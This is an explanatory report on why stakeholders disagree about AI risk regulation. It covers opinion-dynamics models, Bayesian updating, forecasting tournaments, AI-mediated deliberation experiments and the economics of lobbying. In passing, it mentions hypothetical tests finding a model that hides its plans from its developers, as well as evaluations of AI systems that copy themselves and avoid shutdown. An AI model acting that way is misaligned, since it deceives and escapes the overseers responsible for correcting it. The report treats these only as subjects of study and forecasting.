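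*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = average of all *x*ⱼ(*t*) with |*x*ⱼ(*t*) − *x*ᵢ(*t*)| ≤ *ε*

With *ε* = 0.2, the campaign group at 0.9 and the developer at 0.1 ignore each other, so neither moves. In a larger group, the outcome depends on who holds opinions between theirs. If five people start at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each listens only to their nearest neighbours at first, but the outer ones gradually move inwards, and after six rounds all five are at 0.5. Without the person at 0.5, the other four form two pairs at 0.2 and 0.8 after one round and never move again.

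The person in the middle only needs opinions close enough to each side's for both to listen, and doesn't have to be especially persuasive. Bristow and colleagues' "surprising validators" might fill this role in the AI debate, although a model that represents each person's opinions as a single number can't capture their unusual mix of views.

Schawe and Hernández (2020), in *When open mindedness hinders consensus*, report that a large population in which everyone has the same tolerance, *ε*, always reaches a single opinion once *ε* exceeds about 0.2. Below that, the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes the transition from many groups to one as irregular, with some increases in *ε* leading away from consensus. The review also notes that if opinions move too quickly, the intermediate ones may disappear before they have drawn in the extremes.

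In all these models, people only move towards one another, so nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start. The models can explain why the campaign group and the developer fail to agree, but not why a discussion might push moderate people apart. Some researchers have therefore added repulsion, where people move away from those they dislike or find too different. Repulsion produces two extreme camps almost automatically, but it isn't clear that people behave this way.

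### Exchanging arguments instead of opinions

In Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache's 2013 model, people pass on arguments, and their opinions can polarise without repulsion. According to Banisch and Shamon, the model has 30 arguments for a proposal and 30 against, but each person can keep only 10 in mind. When someone hears a new argument, it replaces the one they heard longest ago. Their opinion is the balance of arguments for and against among the 10.

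Two legislators might each have in mind six arguments for independent audits and four against, but not the same six in favour. If the first tells the second about an audit that caught a fraud, and the second forgets a worry about cost, the second now has seven arguments for audits and three against, and so holds a more extreme opinion than before. Under DeGroot's rule, talking would have changed nothing because the two already agreed.

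This only splits a whole population if people mostly talk to those with similar opinions, which is called homophily. In Mäs and Flache's model, the chance that two people talk depends on how similar their opinions are, compared with everyone else's. If this preference is strong enough, people in each camp circulate their own arguments and gradually forget the other side's, until the two camps are at opposite ends of the scale. Without this preference, everyone ends up with the same arguments and therefore the same view.

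The result does not depend much on the model's details. Banisch and Olbrich (2018), in *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment*, simplified the model and still got two camps. They compare this to one species becoming two when animals mate only with those that resemble them and the gene pools separate. The camps form even though nobody in the model misjudges an argument or dislikes the other side.

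Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) concluded in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* that homophily alone is not enough to polarise opinion. They modelled people who also interpret what they hear in favour of their present opinion, and found that a divided network could produce polarisation, lasting disagreement or consensus, depending on the strength of that bias. This conflicts less than it seems to with the conclusion that homophily can be enough when people exchange arguments. Allies who exchange arguments can become more extreme than either was before. That can't happen if they only average their opinions, so something else has to cause the polarisation.

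### Favouring arguments that fit

In Mäs and Flache's model, people accept a good point from either side equally readily. But psychologists have found in many experiments that people tend to rate an argument more highly if it supports what they already think, which is called biased processing. In *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, Banisch and Shamon (2022) added this bias to the argument exchange model and used an experiment to estimate its strength.

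Their simulated people know four arguments for something and four against, and believe or reject each one. The opinion *o* is the number of arguments they believe in favour minus the number they believe against, so it runs from −4 to +4. When such a person hears an argument in favour, they accept it with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βo*)),

and for an argument against, *o* changes sign. The number *β* measures the strength of the bias. If *β* is 0, people accept every argument with a probability of 50 percent. If *β* is 0.5, someone at +2 accepts an argument in favour 73 percent of the time and an argument against 27 percent of the time.

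Suppose this person now reads a balanced set, with as many arguments for as against. Two effects compete. They already believe most of the arguments in favour, so most of what could be new to them is on the other side, and this pulls them towards the middle. But they are also more likely to reject what is on the other side. Banisch and Shamon derived the average change:

E[Δ*o* | *o*] = 2 tanh(*βo*/2) − *o*/2

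The first term pushes opinions outwards and the second pulls them inwards. For someone at +2, the formula gives a change of −1 with no bias, about −0.08 with *β* = 0.5 and about +0.52 with *β* = 1. When *o* is small, tanh(*βo*/2) is close to *βo*/2, so the whole expression is close to (*β* − ½)*o*. Balanced information therefore moves people towards the middle when *β* is below ½ and towards the extremes when it is above ½. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether balanced arguments polarise people. Banisch and Shamon suggest that the bias may have been below this threshold for some topics and above it for others.

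They estimated *β* from an online experiment that Shamon and colleagues ran in Germany in 2017. It had 1,078 participants, who gave their opinions on six ways of generating electricity: coal, gas, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar and biomass. Each then read seven arguments for and seven against one of the six, chosen at random, rated how persuasive each argument was, and gave their opinion again. Most people on each side found the arguments for their own view more persuasive, and the effect was largest among people with extreme opinions.

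The value of *β* that best predicted the changes in opinion was about 0.5, almost exactly at the threshold. It was about 0.3 for gas and biomass and about 0.6 for the other four. Banisch and Shamon speculate that people had argued about coal, wind and solar power for longer and had more settled beliefs. If so, balanced debate about AI rules may do more good while the topic is fairly new to most people. But nobody has estimated *β* for AI, and professional lobbyists and campaigners are likely to have more settled beliefs than the public.

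To see how the bias affects groups, Banisch and Shamon simulated groups of 100 people who pass arguments to each other at random. With no bias, the groups took about 5,000 rounds on average to agree, usually on a moderate position. With *β* of 0.25 or more, still well below the threshold, they took fewer than 500 rounds, but everyone ended up at the same extreme. Chance determined which extreme, so an outsider can't infer from rapid agreement in such a group which side had the better case.

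Above *β* = ½, some groups first split into two extreme camps, and above 0.8 all of them did. The split lasted for hundreds of rounds at 0.8 and thousands when *β* was above 1, until one camp happened to gain a majority and its arguments drew in the rest. With even slight homophily, where only people at the two opposite ends refuse to talk to each other, groups can split when *β* is below ½. Once everyone has reached one of the two ends, the split is permanent, because nobody is left who will talk to both camps.

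In their other paper, Banisch and Shamon added a neutral source of information to their simulation, which supplies random arguments from both sides in equal measure. They found that it could make a split into two camps more likely at lower levels of bias, because both camps keep receiving arguments they accept. A legislature that commissions an even-handed report on AI risk could see the same effect if its members are biased enough. However, the simulation leaves out trust in the source and the quality of the arguments, which an official report might improve.

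### What ideal reasoners would conclude

The models so far describe how people might actually behave, but economists and philosophers have also asked how perfectly rational people would respond to disagreement. Such people hold beliefs as probabilities and update them with Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two such people have the same prior and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, so they cannot "agree to disagree". Having the same prior means that they would give the same probabilities if neither had any private information. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) calls people with the same prior "like-minded". They may disagree at first because they have seen quite different evidence. But each treats the other's estimate as a sign of what the other has seen, and if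 they keep announcing and revising their estimates, they can't settle on different numbers.

Common knowledge is a demanding condition because it requires both people to know each other's estimate, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that they know, and so on. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example in which both people know each other's estimate, but one doesn't know that the other knows theirs, and the estimates can still differ.

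The conversation need not take very long. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people with the same prior can very probably bring their estimates within *ε* of each other by exchanging a number of bits proportional to 1/*ε*². The length doesn't depend on how much each person knows, but halving the gap they are willing to leave makes the conversation about four times as long.

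*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) discusses how people can agree without pooling what they know. Suppose two people each toss a coin in private and want to know whether the coins match. Each says the chance is 50 percent, so they agree at once, although they could find the answer by showing each other their coins. Experts on an AI panel who announce the same probability of disaster might likewise not have shared the evidence behind their estimates.

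The parties in the AI debate probably don't meet Aumann's conditions. Some start from very different views of how technology works. Listeners may also suspect that a company or a campaign group is shading its estimate, and then the announcement tells them little about its evidence. For people with different priors, the useful form of Bayes' rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For example, a sceptic might give a 10 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that people will lose control of advanced AI within 20 years, while a worried researcher gives it 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. A test then finds that a new model hides its plans from its developers, and both think this result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.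 Multiplying their odds by 4 moves the sceptic to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent, and the researcher to 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

The gap has grown from 40 percentage points to 49, even though both have moved in the same direction and reasoned correctly. If more evidence of the same strength arrives, and each piece is independent of the others, the gap soon shrinks:

| Pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Worried researcher | Gap (points) |
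|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 50.0% | 40.0 |
| 1 | 30.8% | 80.0% | 49.2 |
| 2 | 64.0% | 94.1% | 30.1 |
| 3 | 87.7% | 98.5% | 10.8 |

This depends on both of them reading the evidence in the same way. Suppose the sceptic thinks the test shows that developers can catch a deceptive model before release, and that such a result is four times as likely if people will keep control. The sceptic's likelihood ratio is then ¼, so their odds fall to 1 to 36, or just under 3 percent, while the researcher's estimate still rises to 80 percent. The same test result has moved them in opposite directions and nearly doubled the gap between them, even though both did the arithmetic correctly.

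This is a realistic problem for the AI debate. Koçak and colleagues traced most disagreements about existential risk to forecasts and causal claims, which are the beliefs that determine a likelihood ratio. It would help if both sides committed to a ratio before the test, when neither knows which result will favor them.

Someone with good grounds for a view can reasonably suspect that an argument against it contains an error, as most physicists do when they hear of a perpetual motion machine. The German participants' biased processing, meaning their preference for arguments on their own side, may therefore be partly sensible, but the experiment can't show how much of it is.

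### What researchers have tested on people

The Friedkin–Johnsen model has the longest experimental record. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) reports that experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported it. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) reports a stronger claim, made in 2017 by Friedkin himself and Francesco Bullo, that it is the only such model tested in a sustained series of experiments on people. That claim predates the energy study. Small discussion groups also differ greatly from companies and governments in a dispute that lasts for years.

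The evidence for biased processing is good for individuals but weaker for groups. The German participants were volunteers from a survey panel, so they may not resemble the wider population, and they gave their second opinion within minutes of reading. To test the model on a larger scale, Banisch and Shamon compared its simulated groups with the opinions that all 1,078 participants held about each technology. After they fitted *β* and the amount of outside information to the data, the match was almost perfect in all six cases, and the best values of *β* were again moderate. But they acknowledge that other models might fit equally well. They also had no later measurements, so the match shows that the model can reproduce people's opinions but doesn't show that people formed them this way.

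There is less support for repulsion, the assumption that people shift their opinions away from those of others whom they dislike or who differ from them. *Is there negative social influence?* (2014) describes an experiment that tested this assumption, and Banisch and Shamon cite it as a challenge to repulsion.

The hardest test for a model is predicting how opinions will change. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, tried this with four models: Hegselmann and Krause's, a similar one in which people meet in pairs, one derived from experimental data and one that combines several psychological effects. They used the European Social Survey, which has asked people in many countries the same questions about every two years since 2002. They chose six questions on which opinions had shifted noticeably, such as immigration in the United Kingdom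 and satisfaction with democracy in Finland, tuned each model on earlier rounds of the survey and used it to predict later ones.

None of the four models consistently did better than assuming that opinions would not change. Tuning even tended to disable the models, for example by setting *ε* so low that nobody influenced anybody. The method seems sound, because it generally worked on artificial data, except with the most random of the four models. However, the survey has different respondents each time and doesn't record who talked to whom. Moor-Smith and Carpentras did not test the Friedkin–Johnsen model or any argument exchange model. But one of the models that failed came from experiments on individuals, which is a reason to be careful with Banisch and Shamon's simulated groups too.

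Aumann's theorem follows logically from its assumptions, but it takes evidence to determine whether stakeholders come close to meeting them. The energy experiment suggests that many people do not.

Nobody appears to have fitted any of these models to the debate about AI. Koçak and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave, but not how their opinions changed after they heard each other's reasons. To fit the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a researcher would need to measure the same people's opinions several times and know whose opinions they had seen in between. The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues came close to this by collecting repeated ratings. Experiments in which people argue about AI can at least measure opinions before and after a conversation, though they usually include only one conversation.

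## Experiments in which people with opposing views argue about AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including specialists in threats such as AI or nuclear war and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions on many subjects. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither materially changed the other's views. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster.

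Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly understood the case for AI risk, or that the specialists had not included its best advocates. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023 and published the results in March 2024.

### An eight-week adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents have to show that they can describe each other's views fairly, then agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people for each side. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1 percent and explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.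 Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four.

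The main measure was each person's estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse of the population or the economy to a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
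| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' arguments probably explain little of even the small drop in the concerned participants' forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60 to 30 percent, partly for that reason. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans appeared, one had come to think that AI might take over without causing a catastrophe of this kind, and one gave no reason. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, so their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

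The project had no comparison group of people who followed the same news without taking part, so it could not separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of events. The institute's choice of participants also made large changes less likely, because the sceptics had already been through four months of argument in 2022 without becoming very worried.

### Why the forecasts barely moved

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the result. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for both positions, and each side's account of its opponents' arguments largely matched the opponents' own. Both sides understood, for example, that the sceptics doubted whether anything could kill literally everyone, and that the concerned participants thought nobody knew how to give a very capable AI system the right goals. But listing an argument is weak evidence of understanding it,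 and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

The participants also found no question about the next few years whose answer would do much to settle their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. If no such finding appeared by 2030, the concerned participants would be somewhat reassured. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5 percent.

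Part of the reason is mathematical. If someone's forecasts are consistent, their present forecast is the average of the forecasts they would hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(yes) × *P*(catastrophe | yes) + *P*(no) × *P*(catastrophe | no)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person at 25 percent who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a question will resolve yes. This person would fall to 6.2 percent after a yes and rise to 29.7 percent after a no. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current one, and 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. The same rule means that a sceptic at 0.1 percent can't give more than a 10 percent chance to ending up at 1 percent or higher, because 10 percent of 1 percent already makes up the full 0.1 percent. Evidence could still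 change a sceptic's mind completely, but no consistent sceptic expects it to. Their Forecasting Research Institute report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, notes that if a single question could be expected to close most of a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

The two groups' best cruxes also differed. The concerned participants' were mostly about research on giving AI the right goals, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that try to gain power. Evidence about AI's near-term economic effects, a common topic in public debate, would not have changed either group's views much. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. That could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a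 sign of surprising new evidence. The result fits the idea that people listen to "surprising validators" from their own side.

The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances of at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, over the next thousand years: 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force in the world in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

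These dates reflected different assumptions about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. Eight weeks of argument about AI may be too short to change such general assumptions, which people build from everything else they know.

The lack of movement also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent gave complicated answers. The audience may gain most. Koçak and colleagues suggest that explaining where two experts disagree can help undecided members of the public, even if the experts never agree. Legislators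 who are new to the subject are in much the same position.

### What the institute has found since

The 2023 forecasts were made when GPT-4 was new. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions from the 2022 tournament had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. On AI, however, both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists gave probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the results that language models achieved on three tests, while superforecasters gave 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. These forecasts support the concerned side's view of the speed of progress. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, since people can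 be right about test scores and wrong about what follows from them.

Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Experts are therefore far from sharing a single view that superforecasters could adopt.

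The panel's forecasts did converge somewhat. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members forecast how important AI would be in 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, although about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The participants had not gone through eight weeks of debate, so a more likely cause is what they saw AI systems do during those months, though the survey can't prove this.

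On questions closer to regulation, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts by June 2026. The median expert put the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 percent. The public's figure was 35 percent. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute's chief executive wrote in the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that superforecasters and specialists have agreed relatively closely on biological and cyber risks from AI.

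These disasters are much smaller than extinction, and the panel's experts are not the 11 people the institute picked in 2023 for being worried. Nobody knows whether the two original camps have moved closer together. But incident reports and outside tests are partly meant for these smaller, nearer dangers, so legislators may need less agreement about extinction than the 2023 result suggests.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on forecasts

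Two groups of writers have tried to find out how much they could agree on without changing their forecasts about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors, who published "AI 2027" in April 2025, expect AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI systems can do AI research. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who published "AI as Normal Technology" the same month, expect gradual change like that brought by electricity and the internet.

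Members of the "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" sides debated each other several times without settling their disagreement. In AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the "AI 2027" side disputed six of the other side's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without making sure the systems have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, had a section on why a middle ground between the two positions is hard to find.

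In November 2025 they nevertheless published a joint statement. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, open by setting out their opposing forecasts and then say that they have more in common than readers might expect. A summary of the statement lists the measures that Kapoor and his co-authors accept:

- AI systems should not control critical systems on their own.
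- Developers should be transparent and undergo independent audits.
- Governments should build up their ability to track AI development.
- Nobody should let AI systems improve themselves without monitoring.
- People should be able to benefit from AI as it spreads through the economy.

The two sides also share some reasons. Both think that AI systems will keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029, and that developers can't rely on training alone to make a model safe. Other reasons probably differ. Someone who expects normal progress can oppose giving AI control of a power grid because it makes rare but serious mistakes, while someone who expects superintelligence can do so because the system might turn against its operators. Audits may also be cheap enough to be worthwhile under either forecast.

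This statement is a good example of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement, and is closer to that than to a compromise because nobody had to give up much. Five people chose to write it, so we can't tell from it how often opponents would reach such an agreement. Accepting independent audits in principle also leaves open who should choose and pay the auditor, one of the problems that came up at the Washington panel in December 2026.

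### How easily groups agree on general statements

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) shows that agreement on a general text can mean little. In the study, AI agents deliberated on behalf of simulated citizens. A language model wrote a life story for each citizen, drawing on US statistics for traits such as age and occupation. An agent then interviewed the citizen and represented them in a group discussion, where each agent sent one message per round. After every round, another AI system drafted a policy and revised it based on what the agents had said.

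The topic was how to govern AI swarms, large groups of AI agents that act together. The deliberating agents had sensible ideas, such as requiring human approval for high-stakes actions and protecting agents that report misbehaviour by others. But all 1,000 deliberations ended after the minimum number of rounds, because everyone already agreed and the simulated citizens were readily satisfied with the text.

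Human groups would probably be slower to agree. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents drifted from their assigned political positions towards the language model's default ones, so some of the agreement may come from the models. Still, a group that only has to approve a list of good ideas has little reason to disagree, because adding one idea doesn't require dropping another.

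Anthis and colleagues therefore gave the agents a budget to divide between four priorities. On AI and privacy, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Now every percentage point for one priority had to come from another, and the outcomes varied more. The researchers measured how close the final budget was to what each citizen had wanted:

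similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |wanted share − final share|

If a citizen wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group splits it equally, the differences add up to 40 points and the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 of these deliberations, agents gained influence if their citizens told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. Speaking later also helped. Instructions to use structured logic instead of personal stories and emotional appeals made no significant difference. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes the best argument will win, but they describe how language models respond to one another and may not apply to a committee of people. Critics of human deliberation have long complained that it similarly favours people who already have status and speak well.

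The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, who each took part in three versions of the budget task on AI safety topics. In one, the participants themselves argued with four AI agents. In another, an agent argued on their behalf, and in the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy. Their preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after they argued for themselves and 13.9 points after an agent represented them. No group simply answered twice, so part of the movement may be ordinary inconsistency. The averages also don't show whether people moved towards those they disagreed with.

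### Groups of citizens and AI-written statements

In an earlier experiment, published in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI to help groups of real people agree. Their system, the "Habermas Machine", is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that the better argument should prevail over pressure and bargaining power. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept, the members criticise the leading draft, and the model revises it. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part. Participants often preferred the results to statements by human mediators, as Anthis and colleagues note, and their views tended to move closer together afterwards.

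The questions covered British politics in general, so the experiment didn't test the method on AI rules. It also has the weakness that the budget task exposed, because members judged a statement without having to pay for anything in it. The method might still help negotiators who agree more than they realise, as happened with "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology".

Other projects ask citizens to discuss AI without a machine mediator. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced material, talks in moderated small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. If the organisers also survey similar people who did not take part, they can separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news, which the 2023 collaboration could not do. In 2023, Meta and researchers at Stanford University held such a forum with about 1,500 people in Brazil,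 Germany, Spain and the United States. It dealt mainly with how chatbots should behave, a question on which participants had less at stake than a developer facing a licensing law.

A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer and ends in joint recommendations. Belgium convened one on AI in 2024, with 60 people chosen by lot. A government can learn from such recommendations what ordinary people will accept once they have had time to think. But assembly members are also tempted to agree on general wording, and the assembly disbands before anyone has to turn that wording into law.

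### Getting legislators to pay attention

Legislators are harder to study because few will take the time for an experiment. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff avoided this problem by working with a think tank that emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Some received expert information, others received a story, and a control group received a more neutral message. The researchers recorded who followed the links in the emails. They reported in 2023 that both expertise and stories attracted more interest than the neutral message, and that stories did about as well as expertise.

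The random assignment makes this strong evidence about attention, but the experiment measured clicks, not votes or whether anyone changed their mind about a bill. It does suggest that a campaigner or a company with a good story can get as much attention as a researcher with good data, which favors whoever has the better story, whether or not they have the better case.

### Beliefs, policies and goodwill

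People can change what they expect from AI, which rules they support, or how they feel about their opponents without changing the other two. The 2023 collaboration measured expectations but did not ask participants to rate any rule. This omission matters because several sceptics considered even a small risk alarming. One said that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity warranted the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. If many sceptics think like this, the two sides could have supported much the same law from the first day, and their failure to agree on a probability after eight weeks would have made little practical difference.

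Most participants were satisfied with the opposing group at the end of the collaboration, though moderators had stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. Nobody asked the question at the start, so these figures don't show that talking improved relations. In a separate study that Anthis and colleagues cite, AI suggestions during political chats did improve participants' impression of the conversation, but left their policy attitudes unchanged. Goodwill of this sort may still help negotiators, who have to keep meeting after they have failed to persuade each other.

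None of these experiments asked people who would gain or lose money from a rule to agree on it. The institute paid the 2023 participants by the hour, so nobody earned more by holding out or giving in, though some of the concerned participants had a professional interest because they worked on AI safety. The later panels include industry leaders, but only as forecasters. The Americans in the budget task divided imaginary money, and the state legislators only had to decide whether to open a link. A developer's lobbyist would have instructions from an employer, and could be persuaded without being free to say so.

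## How economic interests shape positions on safety rules

A lobbyist's instructions usually depend on what a rule would cost the employer and how it would affect competitors. Economists have several theories about how these interests shape regulation, and not all predict that companies will oppose it.

### Who pays and who benefits

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose an audit rule would cost five AI developers $10 million each and be worth 50 cents to each of 200 million people. The public would gain $100 million and the companies would lose $50 million, so the rule looks worthwhile. But each company would have good reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly anyone would write to a legislator over 50 cents.

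Someone who thinks AI might kill them has much more than 50 cents at stake, but Olson's collective action problem still applies. One letter barely affects the outcome, and people who write no letters get the same protection as those who do.

George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often seek regulation and get it on terms that suit them. One of his examples was the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where railways carried goods over short distances, and so competed most directly with trucks, and looser where farmers owned many trucks.

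Legislatures sometimes impose costs on a few companies for the benefit of everyone else, as they did with car safety and pollution laws in the 1960s and 1970s. The political scientist James Q. Wilson credited such laws to "policy entrepreneurs", people who use a scandal or disaster to mobilise a public that would not have organised itself. Frontier AI safety rules would distribute costs and benefits in much the same way, since only a handful of developers would pay for most of them.

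### Why a company might want a rule

A rule that costs a company money can still make it richer if the rule costs its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed this effect in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). Suppose a safety rule adds $1 per customer to a large developer's costs and $4 to a smaller rival's, and the market price rises by $3. The large developer now earns $2 more per customer and the rival earns $1 less. But if customers can switch to a free foreign model that doesn't have to follow the rule, and the price therefore rises by only 50 cents, both developers lose money on the change.

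Companies seldom argue for a rule by saying it will hurt a competitor. Bruce Yandle, an economist formerly at the US Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how they can benefit from other people's moral arguments. His example was bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for religious reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave legislators a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the two groups never had to meet.

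The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI in a 2023 essay. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and executives who would profit from barriers to new competitors as the bootleggers. But Andreessen also has a financial interest, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups that such barriers might hurt. The theory applies to opponents of regulation too. An academic who believes in open science and an investor who wants cheap models can oppose the same bill, and the academic's opposition makes the investor's case look better.

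Yandle's theory also doesn't show that a rule is bad. Both groups can be right that the rule reduces a real danger, even if they profit from it.

### Fixed costs and exemptions

Much of the cost of a safety rule is fixed, meaning that it doesn't grow in proportion to sales. A developer needs lawyers, test staff and an auditor whether it has a million customers or a hundred million. If compliance costs $10 million a year, the burden looks like this:

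| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if the rule exempts firms below $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 2% | Nothing |
| $50 million | 20% | Nothing |

Without the exemption, the two smaller firms have the strongest reasons to object, and the largest might welcome a rule that drives them out. The exemption reverses this, because the smaller firms gain a slight advantage, while the largest pays the same as before and the rule no longer drives out any of its small competitors.

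Some smaller firms may still object. A company with revenue of $900 million that expects to pass $1 billion next year will soon have to pay. Investors in start-ups hope their companies will become large, so they also care about the rules for large companies. A small business that builds on someone else's model may fear that the developer will raise prices or stop publishing models openly.

That last worry helps explain why start-ups opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on severe AI risks. The governor vetoed the bill, whose final version applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, an amount almost no start-up could afford. Yet Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains new firms, had organised a letter from more than 100 start-ups opposing an earlier version.

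In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that a fixed threshold based on a model's characteristics will cover many more models as the technology advances, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate the leading companies than individual models. Under his scheme, developers who chose to be certified by government-authorised private bodies would be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models. This gives companies a financial reason to accept oversight. But certifiers would compete for customers, which gives them a reason to be lenient, so Ball adds safeguards against falling standards.

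### The value of one rule in place of many

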